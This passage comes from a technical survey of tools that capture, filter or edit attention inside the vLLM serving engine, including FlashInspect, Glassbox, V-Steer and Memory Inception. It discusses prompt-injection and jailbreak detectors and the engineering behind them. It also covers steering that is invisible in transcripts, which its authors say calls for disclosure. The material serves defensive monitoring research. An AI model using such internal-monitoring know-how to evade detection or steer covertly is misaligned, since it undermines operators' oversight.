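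A better test is to also save the values and head outputs for a few prompts. The recomputed weights multiplied by the values should equal the kernel's head output. In the example with the sink, the analyzer's weights give (0.335, 1.420), but the kernel returns (0.269, 1.141). The test prompts should be longer than the model's attention window.

Of these errors, a missing sink doesn't affect Attention Tracker's focus score, because it multiplies $a_h(I)$ and $a_h(U)$ by the same factor, which cancels. A wrong scale does change the score. If the instruction and the query were one token each, and the instruction's true score were higher by 1, the instruction's share would be 0.73. Applying Llama's scale to Granite would raise it to 0.99999.

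Storing the engine's cache in 8 bits adds another mismatch, because a hook on the attention module's inputs captures the keys before they are rounded.

### Cached prefixes and latent attention

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. With prefix caching, vLLM keeps the keys and values of this shared text and reuses them, so it doesn't process those tokens again for later requests. PyTorch's *Enabling vLLM V1 on AMD GPUs With Triton* lists prefix caching among the optimizations that vLLM's 2025 redesign aimed to turn on by default.

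A worker that copies keys as the model computes them then misses the keys of the cached tokens. Suppose the standing instructions are 1,000 tokens long and the user's query is 200. The worker captures 1,200 keys on the first request but may capture only about 200 on the second. The analyzer could still produce a row of attention weights that sums to one over those 200 tokens. This would be especially serious for Attention Tracker, because it measures the share of attention that goes to the instruction, and the instruction's tokens are the ones missing.

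Ko and colleagues do not discuss this case. Turning off prefix caching would avoid it but make the engine repeat work. A worker could instead use the block table to read the missing keys from the paged cache, but the cache does not hold queries, so the attention rows for the cached tokens would still be missing.

Latent attention needs a different worker, preferably one that saves the latent vectors, the position keys and the query in its absorbed form. Saving the expanded keys that vLLM computes for DeepSeek-V3 in prefill would take 805 megabytes per layer at 16,384 tokens, about 43 times as much as the latent vectors and position keys, and there are none to save in decode. For models with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the worker would also have to save which tokens each query could attend to.

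### Measured overheads

Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, a presentation from before the release of version 1, timed Attention Tracker on Granite 3.1 8B:

| Setup | Time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without detection | 1.060 s | |
| vLLM Hook with Attention Tracker | 1.072 s | 1% |
| vLLM with an extra model call for detection | 1.153 s | 9% |

The slides omit the prompt length and whether the run without detection used CUDA graphs. If that run did not use them, the 1% excludes any slowdown from switching them off.

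A competing project got a very different result. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used the earlier vLLM Hook to extract the hidden states of every layer from a running server. At just one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as without the plug-in (152 to 252 milliseconds instead of 12 to 34), and each later token took five to eight times as long. They attribute the slowdown to copies to the CPU that made the GPU wait, and to the loss of CUDA graphs.

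The two results are compatible, because copying every layer's hidden states at every step takes much more work than saving keys from 13 layers once per prompt. Neither result covers version 1, for which Ko and colleagues report "only a small decoding overhead" without giving figures. *OrigaMI* (2026), discussed in the next section, measures the overhead of recomputing attention.

The closest evidence that version 1's design helps comes from Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, which also records its copies inside CUDA graphs. On Qwen3-1.7B in Hugging Face's library, DMI-Lib slowed prefill by 1.4% and decode by 5.1%. When they replaced the recorded copies with Python callbacks, the slowdowns rose to 22% and 64%.

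### DMI-Lib, Glassbox and vLLM-Lens

DMI-Lib copies each captured array into a reserved ring of GPU memory, and a separate CPU thread empties the ring while the model keeps running. If data arrives faster than the connection can carry it, the user can either slow the model or drop the data of some requests. Yu and colleagues tested seven capture points per layer, including queries, keys and values, on three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Offline runs took 0.4% to 6.8% longer, compared with 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks. The prompts averaged only 200 to 250 tokens. In a test that ran prefill alone, where data builds up fastest, even a small set of capture points added 13% to 32% overhead.

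Those figures do not include attention patterns, which DMI-Lib cannot read from a fused kernel. It can read them with eager attention, but capturing everything, including the patterns, made the prefill test take 575% to 726% longer. Saving queries and keys with DMI-Lib and recomputing a few heads, as vLLM Hook does, would avoid most of that extra time. The *DMI* project page describes it as a research preview that supports the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

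Yu and colleagues also found that capturing can slightly change a model's output. In Qwen3-0.6B, capture points on queries and keys altered the output in bfloat16 because they kept the compiler from merging neighboring steps, which added a rounding step. In 32-bit precision, the output was unchanged. A copy made immediately before the attention kernel should not have this effect, because the queries and keys have to be in main memory at that point anyway.

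Glassbox, which a March 2026 draft for the vLLM blog introduces, summarizes attention without recomputing the pattern. It lets vLLM's normal kernel finish, collects the queries, and every so many decode steps (32 in one example) reads the keys from the paged cache. It then computes features such as the largest singular values of the score table $QK^{\top}$, which show whether one pattern dominates. The method for this needs only products of the table with a vector *v*:

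$$(QK^{\top})v=Q\,(K^{\top}v)$$

The right-hand side can be computed without forming the table, so one Llama head at 16,384 tokens takes about 4 million multiplications instead of 34 billion. However, the formula as given has no causal mask, so the result also reflects scores for later tokens, which the model never uses.

For features that depend on softmax, Glassbox has a fused kernel that replaces the values with test vectors. This could also work for Attention Tracker. If the "value" is 1 for every instruction token and 0 for all others, the kernel's output for the last token is exactly $a_h(I)$, without the need to save keys or weights.

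In a demonstration on OPT-125M, the ratio of the two largest singular values in layer 1 stayed between 12.5 and 14.4 as the text grew, while in layer 3 it fell from 12.2 to 5.3. According to the post, the steady ratio is a sign of attention to fixed positions. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one head per layer and one short prompt. The server example runs in vLLM's eager mode, without CUDA graphs, and the developers had not yet published overhead figures. Because Glassbox samples, it can also miss a brief change in attention between readings.

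*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in by Alan Cooney, captures and steers the residual stream but does not offer attention. This makes its work across several GPUs simpler, because every GPU in a tensor-parallel group has the same residual stream and the plug-in can capture it from just one. A tool for attention heads has to collect from all of them. vLLM's built-in extraction, which Schmitt-Ulms describes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, is also for hidden states.

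A researcher could still compute attention weights indirectly from either. The residual-stream vectors that enter a layer determine all of its queries and keys, and in Llama 3.1 8B they take up 8,192 bytes per token, compared with 10,240 bytes for the queries and keys. But the researcher would have to repeat the layer's normalization, projections and rotation before computing any scores, and the results of each step could differ from the engine's.

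## OrigaMI: a modified kernel that exports the large attention weights

Recomputing attention weights repeats work the kernel has already done, and gives wrong results if it leaves out a mask or a scale. OrigaMI, a system from the Technion, instead uses a modified kernel, FlashInspect, which exports only the weights that reach a chosen threshold, while the scores are still on the chip.

### Programs inside the engine

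OrigaMI extends vLLM. *xMIx* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) first described it in July, under the name xMIx. A developer writes a small GPU program and attaches it to a named point in chosen layers, where it can read values or overwrite them, either always or only under some condition. For example, a program at layer 1 can look for a certain kind of request, and another at layer 16 can then change the activations for only those requests. OrigaMI builds these programs into the engine's CUDA graphs, so they run without Python, and an operator can switch one on or off without restarting the engine.

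Four of the available points give access to attention heads:

| Point | What a program finds there |
|---|---|
| `post_qkv` | queries, keys and values before rotation |
| `pre_attn` | the same vectors after rotation |
| inside FlashInspect | attention weights above the threshold |
| `pre_o_proj` | head outputs |

(OrigaMI's name for the third point is "attention scores", but these are weights after softmax.)

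The July version lacked the third point and allowed programs only between the components of a layer. Blum and colleagues wrote that access inside a fused kernel was out of scope. Without that access, they could not implement a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The November 2026 revision added FlashInspect and renamed the system OrigaMI.

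### The algorithm

FlashInspect runs FlashAttention's online softmax, with the same running maximum *m*, sum ℓ and unfinished output *o*, and adds a threshold τ that the user sets. For each block of keys, the kernel does the following:

1. Compute the scores $s_j$, update *m*, compute the partial weights $p_j=e^{s_j-m}$ and update ℓ.
2. Compare each key's running weight, $p_j/\ell$, with τ. This is the weight the key would have if the row ended with the current block.
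3. If the running weight is at least τ, add the key to a list of candidates, along with what the final calculation needs (its score is enough).
4. Update *o*, as usual.

After the last block, the sum is complete and two steps remain:

5. Compute each candidate's final weight from the log-sum-exp *L*, as $e^{s_j-L}$.
6. Export the candidates whose final weight is at least τ and drop the others.

The last row of "Aunt Sally Aunt" shows why the kernel needs both tests. Suppose τ is 0.3, the first block holds the first "Aunt", and the second block holds the other two tokens.

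| Key | Running weight | Candidate | Final weight | Exported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (1st) | 1 | yes | 0.245 | no |
| "Sally" | 0.665 | yes | 0.665 | yes |
| "Aunt" (2nd) | 0.090 | no | 0.090 | no |

The first "Aunt" had a running weight of 1 because it was the only token the kernel had processed. It became a candidate and then failed the final test.

### Why no large weight is lost

The second "Aunt" never became a candidate, and the kernel cannot add it later. This is safe because a running weight can only decrease.

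Let *Z* be the sum of $e^{s_k}$ over all keys processed so far. The kernel stores this sum divided by $e^m$, so $\ell=e^{-m}Z$, and the running weight of key *j* is

$$\frac{p_j}{\ell}=\frac{e^{s_j-m}}{e^{-m}Z}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}$$

Later blocks add positive terms to *Z* and leave $e^{s_j}$ unchanged. If $Z_{\text{test}}$ is the sum when the kernel tests the key and $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the sum over the whole row, then

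$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_{\text{end}}}\;\le\;\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_{\text{test}}}$$

So if the final weight $w_j$ is at least τ, the running weight was at least τ too, and the key is on the candidate list.

Blum and colleagues base their argument on ℓ only growing, which is slightly loose, because the stored ℓ shrinks whenever a much higher score appears. If the first 64 scores are all 0, ℓ is 64. If the next block adds a score of 5 and nothing else significant, ℓ drops to 1.43. The proof depends on *Z*, which rises from 64 to 212 in this example.

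The proof does not depend on the order of the blocks. A kernel that started at the end of the text would collect different candidates but export the same list. The proof also holds if several processors split the keys of one row during decode, because each processor's sum is no larger than the full sum. The final test must then use the log-sum-exp over all the row's keys. Only weights within rounding error of τ can be wrongly exported or omitted.

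### The limit on the list

The weights in a row sum to one. If *n* of them are at least τ, together they come to at least *n*τ, so

$$n\tau\le 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\le\lfloor 1/\tau\rfloor$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.01, a row can have at most 100 entries, because its weights sum to 1. This limit does not depend on the length of the prompt, so for *N* queries one head exports at most $N\lfloor 1/\tau\rfloor$ entries, and memory grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square.

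The table gives the limits for one head at 16,384 tokens, assuming eight bytes per entry (four for the key's position and four for the number). The full pattern would take 537 megabytes.

| Threshold | Entries per row | Entries per head | Exported list | Candidate buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.16 million | 1.3 MB | 21 MB |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.6 million | 13 MB | 210 MB |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 16 million | 131 MB | 2.1 GB |

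At a threshold of 0.001 the candidate buffer would be larger than the full attention pattern, so at this prompt length the method makes sense only for higher thresholds.

### The candidate buffer and the overflow flag

The limit of 100 applies to final weights, and a row can have more candidates than that, so Blum and colleagues make the candidate buffer 16 times as large as the limit. If the buffer still fills up, the kernel sets an overflow flag. The guarantee no longer holds for that run, because a key with a large weight may have been left out.

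How likely is an overflow? Suppose block *b* contributes $c_b$ candidates and the kernel adds the block to the sum before testing its keys. Each candidate makes up at least a fraction τ of the new sum $Z_b$, so the old sum was at most $(1-c_b\tau)Z_b$. This means that $\ln(Z_b/Z_{b-1})$ is at least $c_b\tau$. The first block can contribute at most 1/τ candidates, and adding up the rest gives

$$\text{candidates per row}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\tau}\left(1+\ln\frac{Z_{\text{end}}}{Z_{\text{first}}}\right)$$

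A row can therefore exceed 16 times the limit only if the sum grows by a factor of more than $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, after the first block. With blocks of 64 keys and a prompt of 16,384 tokens, the sum grows 256-fold if the later scores resemble the first ones. For the row to overflow, the later scores would have to be about 9.5 higher than the first ones. This could happen in a head that attends weakly to the start of a long text and strongly to the end. Many heads instead give the first token a large weight, which makes the sum large from the start and keeps the number of candidates low.

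With a threshold of 0.01 and eight bytes per candidate, the buffer needs 410 kilobytes per query token for the 32 heads of a Llama 3.1 8B layer. This is negligible during decode, but processing 2,048 prompt tokens together requires 0.84 gigabytes. The layers can share this memory if the engine empties the buffer after each one. In July, Blum and colleagues put the memory for all their test programs at a few megabytes, but those programs did not include FlashInspect.

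### Cost compared with recomputation

Blum and colleagues timed FlashInspect in vLLM on A100 GPUs, using Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output. They compared it with recomputing the attention weights outside the kernel:

| Method | Latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInspect | +4.9% | −5.2% |
| Recomputation | +22.7% | −19.9% |

The OrigaMI paper summarizes the advantage as about 4.5 times. This is closer to the ratio of the latency figures (4.6) than to that of the throughput figures (3.8).

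The difference makes sense because the kernel already has the partial weights and the sum on the chip, while recomputation has to load the keys again and repeat the query-key products and the exponentials. The kernel can test $p_j\ge\tau\ell$ instead of dividing, which adds one comparison per score to the 256 multiplications that the head performs for that score and its value. It writes to main memory only when a key passes the test.

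During decode, recomputing attention weights is slow mainly because the GPU has to read the keys again. Suppose the engine serves eight requests at once, each with 16,384 tokens of context. At every step, the GPU reads 16 gigabytes of model weights and 17 gigabytes of cache. Recomputing the new row of attention weights for every head means reading the cache's 8.6 gigabytes of keys a second time, which adds about a quarter to the memory traffic. That is close to the measured slowdown, though the test may have used a different batch size.

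Blum and colleagues do not give the threshold they used or the number of layers they monitored, and both affect the overhead. One of their figures shows layers 24 to 31. If they monitored only those eight layers in the test, monitoring all 32 could raise the overhead about fourfold, to roughly 20%.

Recomputation also adds much less overhead when a tool needs only a few rows. In Ko and Chen's test of vLLM Hook, which needed one row from each of 41 heads, it added only 1%. FlashInspect should have the greatest advantage when a tool follows many heads at every generated token.

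FlashInspect also avoids the main risk of recomputation, because the weights it exports come from the scores that produced the head output and so automatically include the right scale, mask, window and rotation. It works with cached prefixes too, since the kernel reads the cached keys anyway. However, FlashInspect is a different program from vLLM's usual kernel and may round differently, so switching it on could slightly change the model's activations. Blum and colleagues checked the July version against ordinary vLLM and got identical tokens, but that version did not contain FlashInspect.

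### Slowdowns of NNsight and TransformerLens

Blum and colleagues also compared OrigaMI with NNsight and TransformerLens. The task was steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream, in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. These are the increases in the average time per generated token, relative to vLLM without steering:

| System | Increase |
|---|---|
| OrigaMI | 1.2% |
| NNsight | 154% |
| TransformerLens | 443% |

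These figures do not measure access to attention, because this kind of steering reads no attention weights and changes no individual head. The research tools are slow mainly because they run the model from Python, one operation at a time, instead of replaying a recorded CUDA graph.

Two other results support this explanation. In the July measurements, steering all 32 layers instead of one raised the overhead only slightly, from 188% to 196% for NNsight and from 420% to 450% for TransformerLens. Most of the overhead therefore came from leaving recorded execution, not from the steering itself. EasySteer, a steering tool built on vLLM, had overhead close to OrigaMI's when it ran inside the CUDA graph, but its time per token rose by up to 68% when it split the graph to make room for its own code.

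TransformerLens also has lower throughput because it does not process several requests together. In July it produced 18 tokens per second, compared with 7,596 for vLLM under load. Its first token arrived after 0.09 seconds instead of 5.3, however, presumably because its requests did not wait in a queue. The lower throughput would hardly matter to a researcher who studies one prompt at a time, but it would be unacceptable to a company with thousands of users.

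### What falls below the threshold

The kernel exports nothing for a head that spreads its attention evenly. If a head gives all 16,384 tokens the same weight, each weight is about 0.00006, far below a threshold of 0.01. The 64 keys in the first block each have a running weight of 1/64, or about 0.016, so they become candidates. In the second block the running weight falls to about 0.008, and no more keys qualify. At the end the kernel drops all 64 candidates, and the list for that row is empty.

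The export can also miss attention that is less evenly spread than this. If a name occurs 200 times in a long document and a head gives each occurrence a weight of 0.005, the head has a clear function, but FlashInspect exports none of these weights. This is more likely in longer texts, where the same total attention can be divided among more tokens.

The exported weights in a row usually sum to less than one, and the shortfall equals the total weight of the keys that missed the threshold. In the small example, the list contains only 0.665, so the other tokens together received 0.335, but the list does not show how much each one received. Dividing the exported weights by their sum would turn 0.665 into 1 and hide the shortfall.

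A small weight can also matter if its value vector is long. A weight of 0.009 on a value vector of length 100 adds a vector of length 0.9 to the head output, while a weight of 0.5 on a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.5. FlashInspect would export only the weight of 0.5.

### Do detectors need the small weights?

Some tools do well without them. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, built a detector called CHARM that looks for statements a model has made up. CHARM treats the tokens as points in a network and connects two of them if at least one head puts a weight above a threshold on the pair. A second, small neural network then marks the suspicious tokens. Frasca and colleagues varied the threshold on answers by Llama 2 7B to questions about documents:

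| Threshold | Connections per text | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,119 | 38.4 |
| 0.1 | 7,459 | 41.0 |
| 0.05 | 14,884 | 40.3 |
| 0.01 | 58,999 | 40.3 |
| 0.001 | 197,785 | 40.1 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. It hardly changed between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.1, although the number of connections fell by 96%. For this detector, a list of large weights contains nearly all the useful information about pairs of tokens. But judging by the number of connections, the texts were only about 600 tokens long, and the same thresholds would remove more of the attention in a text of 16,000 tokens.

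CHARM uses the weight that each token puts on itself in every head, however small, and FlashInspect may not export the small ones. Blum and colleagues include CHARM among the applications that FlashInspect's list can serve, along with two other detectors that depend even more on small weights.

One of these, *Lookback Lens* (2024), computes the ratio $P/(P+R)$ for each head, where *P* is the head's average weight on the prompt tokens and *R* is its average weight on the tokens generated so far. A higher ratio goes with more factual answers in some heads and less factual answers in others. Suppose a head spreads 0.6 of its attention evenly over a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gives 0.1 to each of four of the 100 tokens generated so far. Then *P* is 0.0006, *R* is 0.004 and the ratio is 0.13. A list of weights above 0.01 contains only the four generated tokens, so the ratio computed from it is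 0, the same as for a head that ignores the prompt.

The other detector, LLM-Check, averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself. The list omits self-weights of both 0.009 and 0.00001, although their logarithms are far apart, at −4.7 and −11.5. These missing weights are easier to recover, because computing each one takes only one dot product and the log-sum-exp of its row.

### Exporting statistics instead of weights

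Another modified kernel handles evenly spread attention better. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, export exact summaries of each row, such as its largest weight, its total weight on the prompt and its entropy, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention. Entropy shows how such a summary can fit into the ordinary pass. Since $\log w_j=s_j-L$,

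$$H=-\sum_j w_j\log w_j=L-\sum_j w_j s_j$$

To compute the entropy, the kernel needs only one more running sum, $\sum_j p_j s_j$, which it rescales whenever *m* rises, as it does ℓ. For the last row of "Aunt Sally Aunt", *L* is 2.408 and the weighted average of the scores is 1.575, so the entropy is 0.832. For the head that attends evenly to 16,384 tokens, the entropy is 9.7. From FlashInspect's empty list, one could tell only that it is above $\ln 100$, or 4.6. The kernel can accumulate the total weight on the prompt just as easily, and the *Lookback Lens* ratio can be computed from that total.

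Some detectors need a second pass because they use the total attention that a token receives from all later tokens, which is the sum of a column of the attention pattern. The kernel can add up finished weights only once it knows the denominator of every row, so Volodichev and colleagues go through the scores again. A thresholded list could not replace the column totals, because a token that gets a weight of 0.005 from each of 10,000 later tokens has a total of 50 but never appears on a list with a threshold of 0.01. In their tests, detectors based on column totals from every head beat those based on a few statistics that require less computation in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, although the column-total detectors also had more inputs.

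Volodichev and colleagues also use a second pass to count the weights above a threshold. FlashInspect shows that one pass is enough if the kernel keeps a list of candidates, because the count is then the number of candidates that remain. This doesn't contradict Volodichev and colleagues, who don't claim their methods are optimal.

Computing all the statistics for every head and layer of Qwen3-8B on an H100 added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. Most of the extra time on short texts came from Python code on the CPU. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the same work added about 170% at 2,000 tokens and 6% at 35,000. These figures are not comparable with FlashInspect's, because FlashInspect runs while the engine is serving requests. Volodichev and colleagues ran one text at a time and analyzed complete answers, often by running a small model on text that another model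 had generated. Their kernel does not yet work token by token during generation.

### Which models the tests cover

The test with 16,000 tokens used only Llama 3.1 8B, a grouped-query model. Sharing keys does not complicate FlashInspect, because each query head has its own running sum and list. Blum and colleagues also tested an application that reads the list. They ran it with four grouped-query models, including Mistral Large with 123 billion parameters, but with only 512 tokens of input and 128 of output. Attention takes up a small part of the running time at that length, so those runs give little indication of how much time FlashInspect adds on long texts.

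OrigaMI reports no tests on a model with latent attention. The proof would also hold there, since each head still applies softmax to one row of scores, but the kernels for the expanded and absorbed forms would both need the extra steps. The learned sinks in GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 would not invalidate the proof, because they add a positive term to the softmax denominator, but the final test has to include that term.

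FlashInspect is also read-only. The exported weights are copies, and the kernel has finished the head output by the time it has computed them. A program at `pre_o_proj` can still overwrite that output, but it cannot change a weight and have the kernel use the new value.

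## V-Steer: changing what heads read without leaving the fused kernel

FlashInspect exports attention weights but cannot change them, and other software cannot change them while a fused kernel is running. Most methods that steer attention therefore run eager attention. They also have to repeat the edit for every generated token, because each new query produces a new row of weights. Steering this way requires eager attention for the whole answer, whereas inspecting a prompt's attention pattern takes only one eager pass.

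The values are easier to reach because they are stored in the KV cache, where every later query reads them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* introduced V-Steer in July 2026. The method multiplies the stored values of chosen tokens by a constant, once, at the end of prefill, and the model then generates its answer with the fused kernel as usual. V-Steer is meant to make a model obey its system message (the instructions from whoever deploys it) when the user's message contradicts it.

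### Scaling a value instead of a weight

A head output is a sum of values, each multiplied by its weight, so a factor $m_j$ can go with either one:

$$\sum_j w_j\,(m_j v_j)=\sum_j (m_j w_j)\,v_j$$

Multiplying a token's value by 0.25 gives the same head output as multiplying its attention weight by 0.25 and leaving the other weights unchanged. These effective weights, $m_j w_j$, no longer sum to one.

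A score edit works differently. Adding $\log m_j$ to a score multiplies its exponential by $m_j$, and softmax then divides the row by its new total:

$$o_{\text{score}}=\frac{\sum_j m_j w_j v_j}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The numerator is the output of the value edit, so for the same weights and values, the two edits give head outputs that point in the same direction and differ only in length.

By default, V-Steer multiplies values by 3.5 for text it boosts and by 0.25 for text it suppresses. The table shows each factor applied to "Sally" in the last row of "Aunt Sally Aunt".

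| Edit to "Sally" | Effective weight | Sum of row | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 1 | (0.335, 1.420) |
| Value × 0.25 | 0.166 | 0.501 | (0.335, 0.423) |
| Score + log 0.25 | 0.332 | 1 | (0.668, 0.843) |
| Value × 3.5 | 2.328 | 2.663 | (0.335, 4.747) |
| Score + log 3.5 | 0.874 | 1 | (0.126, 1.782) |

The value edits leave the first number of the output at 0.335, because "Sally" contributes nothing to it. The score edits change that number, because they also change how much weight the head gives the two "Aunt" tokens. V-Steer's developers consider it an advantage that a value edit doesn't change the other tokens' contributions.

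One drawback is that a strong boost may give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. An unedited head can only average its values, and no value in the row has a second number above 2. The second number of the boosted output is 4.747.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) scales cached keys instead, partly because softmax then renormalizes the row without extra computation. This method also works with FlashAttention. At each step, it compares the steered prediction with an unsteered one and weakens the steering if the steered choice looks implausible. This lowers throughput by about 16%. However, scaling a key multiplies its score by the same factor, so scaling up a key reduces attention to its token if the score is negative.

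A value edit does not change the attention weights, so recomputing them from the queries and keys afterwards still gives 0.665 for "Sally".

### Choosing the heads

V-Steer has to be told which tokens state the system's instruction and which state the conflicting one. After prefill, it takes the most likely next token and calculates how much each head adds directly to that token's logit (its score before the final softmax) by reading each passage. The contribution of earlier token *j* through head *h* is

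$$w_j\,(v_j W_O^{h})\cdot r$$

where $r$ is the predicted token's vector in the output vocabulary. If the user's passage contributes more than the system's, V-Steer rescales both passages' values for that head.

This calculation needs attention weights, which a fused prefill does not return. The paper's memory estimate includes storage for every head's full attention pattern, but the formula uses only the last prompt token's row. Running just that token with eager attention would produce that row.

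### Accuracy and side effects

The main test, Control Illusion, gives a model two instructions that it cannot both follow, such as a system message that asks for at least ten sentences and a user message that asks for fewer than five. These are the percentages of answers that followed the system message, for short instructions:

| Model | No steering | Emphasis added to the prompt | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
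| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 10.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 11.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2 | 31.7 | 83.2 |

On IHEval, a broader benchmark, V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 11.4 to 38.3, or to 47.6 with a prompt that explains which messages take priority. V-Steer with this prompt beat HieraCRO, a method that trains the model, by 0.4 to 1.7 points on three of four models but scored 8.8 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B. V-Steer alone did not help with instructions injected into tool outputs. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on these with and without it. The model also scored zero when the instructions did not conflict, so part of the problem may be how it handles tool messages.

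V-Steer's selection method does identify heads that matter for steering. Steering only the unselected heads left accuracy at 5.4%, slightly below no steering. But steering every head worked about as well as steering only the selected ones (83.9% against 83.5%). The main benefit of selection was that fewer answers collapsed into repetition (0.02% instead of 0.29%).

Steering also lowered scores on the two safety categories of IHEval, by 7.5 and 8.6 points, when the instructions agreed. A cruder version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.1 to 57.6. With milder suppression, the score was 64.2 and the model still followed the system message 60.6% of the time.

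### Speed

On an H200, Llama 3.1 8B took 10.3 milliseconds per token without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with a method that edits attention weights. The paper attributes the weight-editing method's slowdown to writing out the attention table at every step, but this can explain only a small part of it. Judging by peak memory, the contexts had at most about 3,600 tokens, and at that length one row of the table for every head takes up 7 megabytes. Even with eager attention's copies of the shared keys and values, the extra memory traffic should take only about 1 of the 14 additional milliseconds. The rest probably comes from launching many small kernels from Python, so a better implementation of weight editing might be much faster.

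Weight editing was also less accurate on Control Illusion, at 58 to 79%. Both edits push a head's output in the same direction, so V-Steer's advantage may come from the longer outputs or from the additional heads it changes in grouped-query models.

### Shared values and latent vectors

In Llama 3.1 8B, V-Steer rescales a shared value if any of the four heads that use it favors the user's passage, so up to three other heads change without meeting the criterion themselves. How much each one changes depends on how much attention it gives that token. Head B from the earlier example shares its values with head A, the head in the table, but gives "Sally" a weight of only 0.063. Multiplying the shared value for "Sally" by 0.25 changes head B's output from (0.937, 0.595) to (0.937, 0.500), a much smaller change than in head A.

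Latent attention is less suitable for V-Steer, because a cached latent vector supplies keys as well as values. Multiplying the latent vector for "Sally" by 0.25 also cuts its score from 2 to 0.5, and the head output becomes (0.693, 0.340) instead of (0.335, 0.423). If the score had been negative, the same edit would have increased attention to the token. The paper tests V-Steer only on grouped-query models. V-Steer could work as intended on latent attention where the software caches expanded values, as Kimi-Linear's Hugging Face code does.

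Prefix caching in a serving engine adds another difficulty. Many requests share the cached values of the same system message, which is the text that V-Steer boosts. Editing those values in place would steer every request that uses them, so the engine would have to give the steered request its own copy.

V-Steer can change the output of attention heads, but in the models tested, only for whole groups of heads at once. It does not make the attention pattern readable during decoding.

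### Removing a head before the output projection

Switching off a single head is simpler and requires no access to the cache. Setting the head's output to zero just before the output projection, as described for Hugging Face's models, works with any fused kernel and affects only that head, even in grouped-query and latent attention.

In Llama 3.1 8B, one token's head outputs take up 8 kilobytes per layer, so the extra work is negligible. In a serving engine, the CUDA graph can include a multiplication by a stored row of ones and zeros, and the operator can change that row between steps. Zeroing a head's 128 columns in the output projection's stored weight matrix removes the head for every request and adds no work.

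A hook at the same point in the model can both read and overwrite a head's output, but it cannot read the attention pattern or stop the head from attending to one particular token.

### Memory Inception: extra text for chosen heads

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give selected heads extra text to attend to. They run a reminder, such as a personality description, through the model in advance and store its keys and values in a separate "bank" for a few layers. With 5 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers selected, each stored token takes 10 KiB, compared with 96 KiB for a prompt token.

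In their vLLM version, the fused kernel first computes the ordinary head output $o$. Separate code compares the query with the bank's keys and computes the bank's own attention output $u$. The two are then mixed, and the result replaces the head output before the output projection:

$$o'=(1-\pi)\,o+\pi\,u$$

In ordinary attention over the prompt and the bank together, the bank's share π would be its sum of exponentials divided by the total for both. Liu and colleagues use averages instead of sums, so a long prompt does not swamp a short bank. Their vLLM version replaces the prompt's average with 1, because it does not compute the prompt's scores separately.

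This can make a large difference. In the last row of "Aunt Sally Aunt", the exponentials sum to 11.107. With a bank of one token that has a score of 1, and no additional gain, the bank's share is as follows:

| Method | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 2.718 / (11.107 + 2.718) | 0.197 |
| Averages | 2.718 / (3.702 + 2.718) | 0.423 |
| vLLM version | 2.718 / (1 + 2.718) | 0.731 |

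In the vLLM version, the share does not depend on how well the prompt matches the query. This may help explain why the steering persisted better than a written instruction as opposing text grew longer. The approximation seems avoidable, since a kernel that returns the log-sum-exp provides the missing sum.

On university physics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 73.9% without guidance, 75.4% with guidance in the prompt and 76.9% with the same kind of guidance in a bank. On applied mathematics, it scored higher with guidance in the prompt (67.3%) than in the bank (63.8%). Generation ran at 51.4 tokens per second with and without the bank, though Liu and colleagues caution that their results do not rigorously establish that the bank reduces latency.

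Memory Inception changes head outputs, and on Llama it can change those of individual query heads. Separate code computes the attention weights on the bank's tokens, so these can be read, but the weights on the prompt remain inside the kernel. Because the reminder is not in the transcript, rerunning a saved transcript would not reproduce its effect. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys the method disclose it and keep audit logs.

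### FlexAttention: editing scores inside the kernel

V-Steer's developers write that any edit to scores or weights requires storing the attention table. FlexAttention, a part of PyTorch, is a counterexample. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Attention*, describe how it compiles a short user-written function into a fused kernel, which applies the function to each score before softmax. This function steers chosen heads toward or away from chosen tokens:

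```python
def steer(score, b, h, q_idx, kv_idx):
    return score + bias[h, kv_idx]
```

Here `bias` is a table with one row per head and one column per token. An entry of $\log m$ multiplies that head's attention weight on that token by *m* before renormalization. For one Llama 3.1 8B layer at 16,384 tokens, the table takes 2 megabytes at four bytes per entry. According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention*, changing the values in such a table doesn't require recompiling the kernel.

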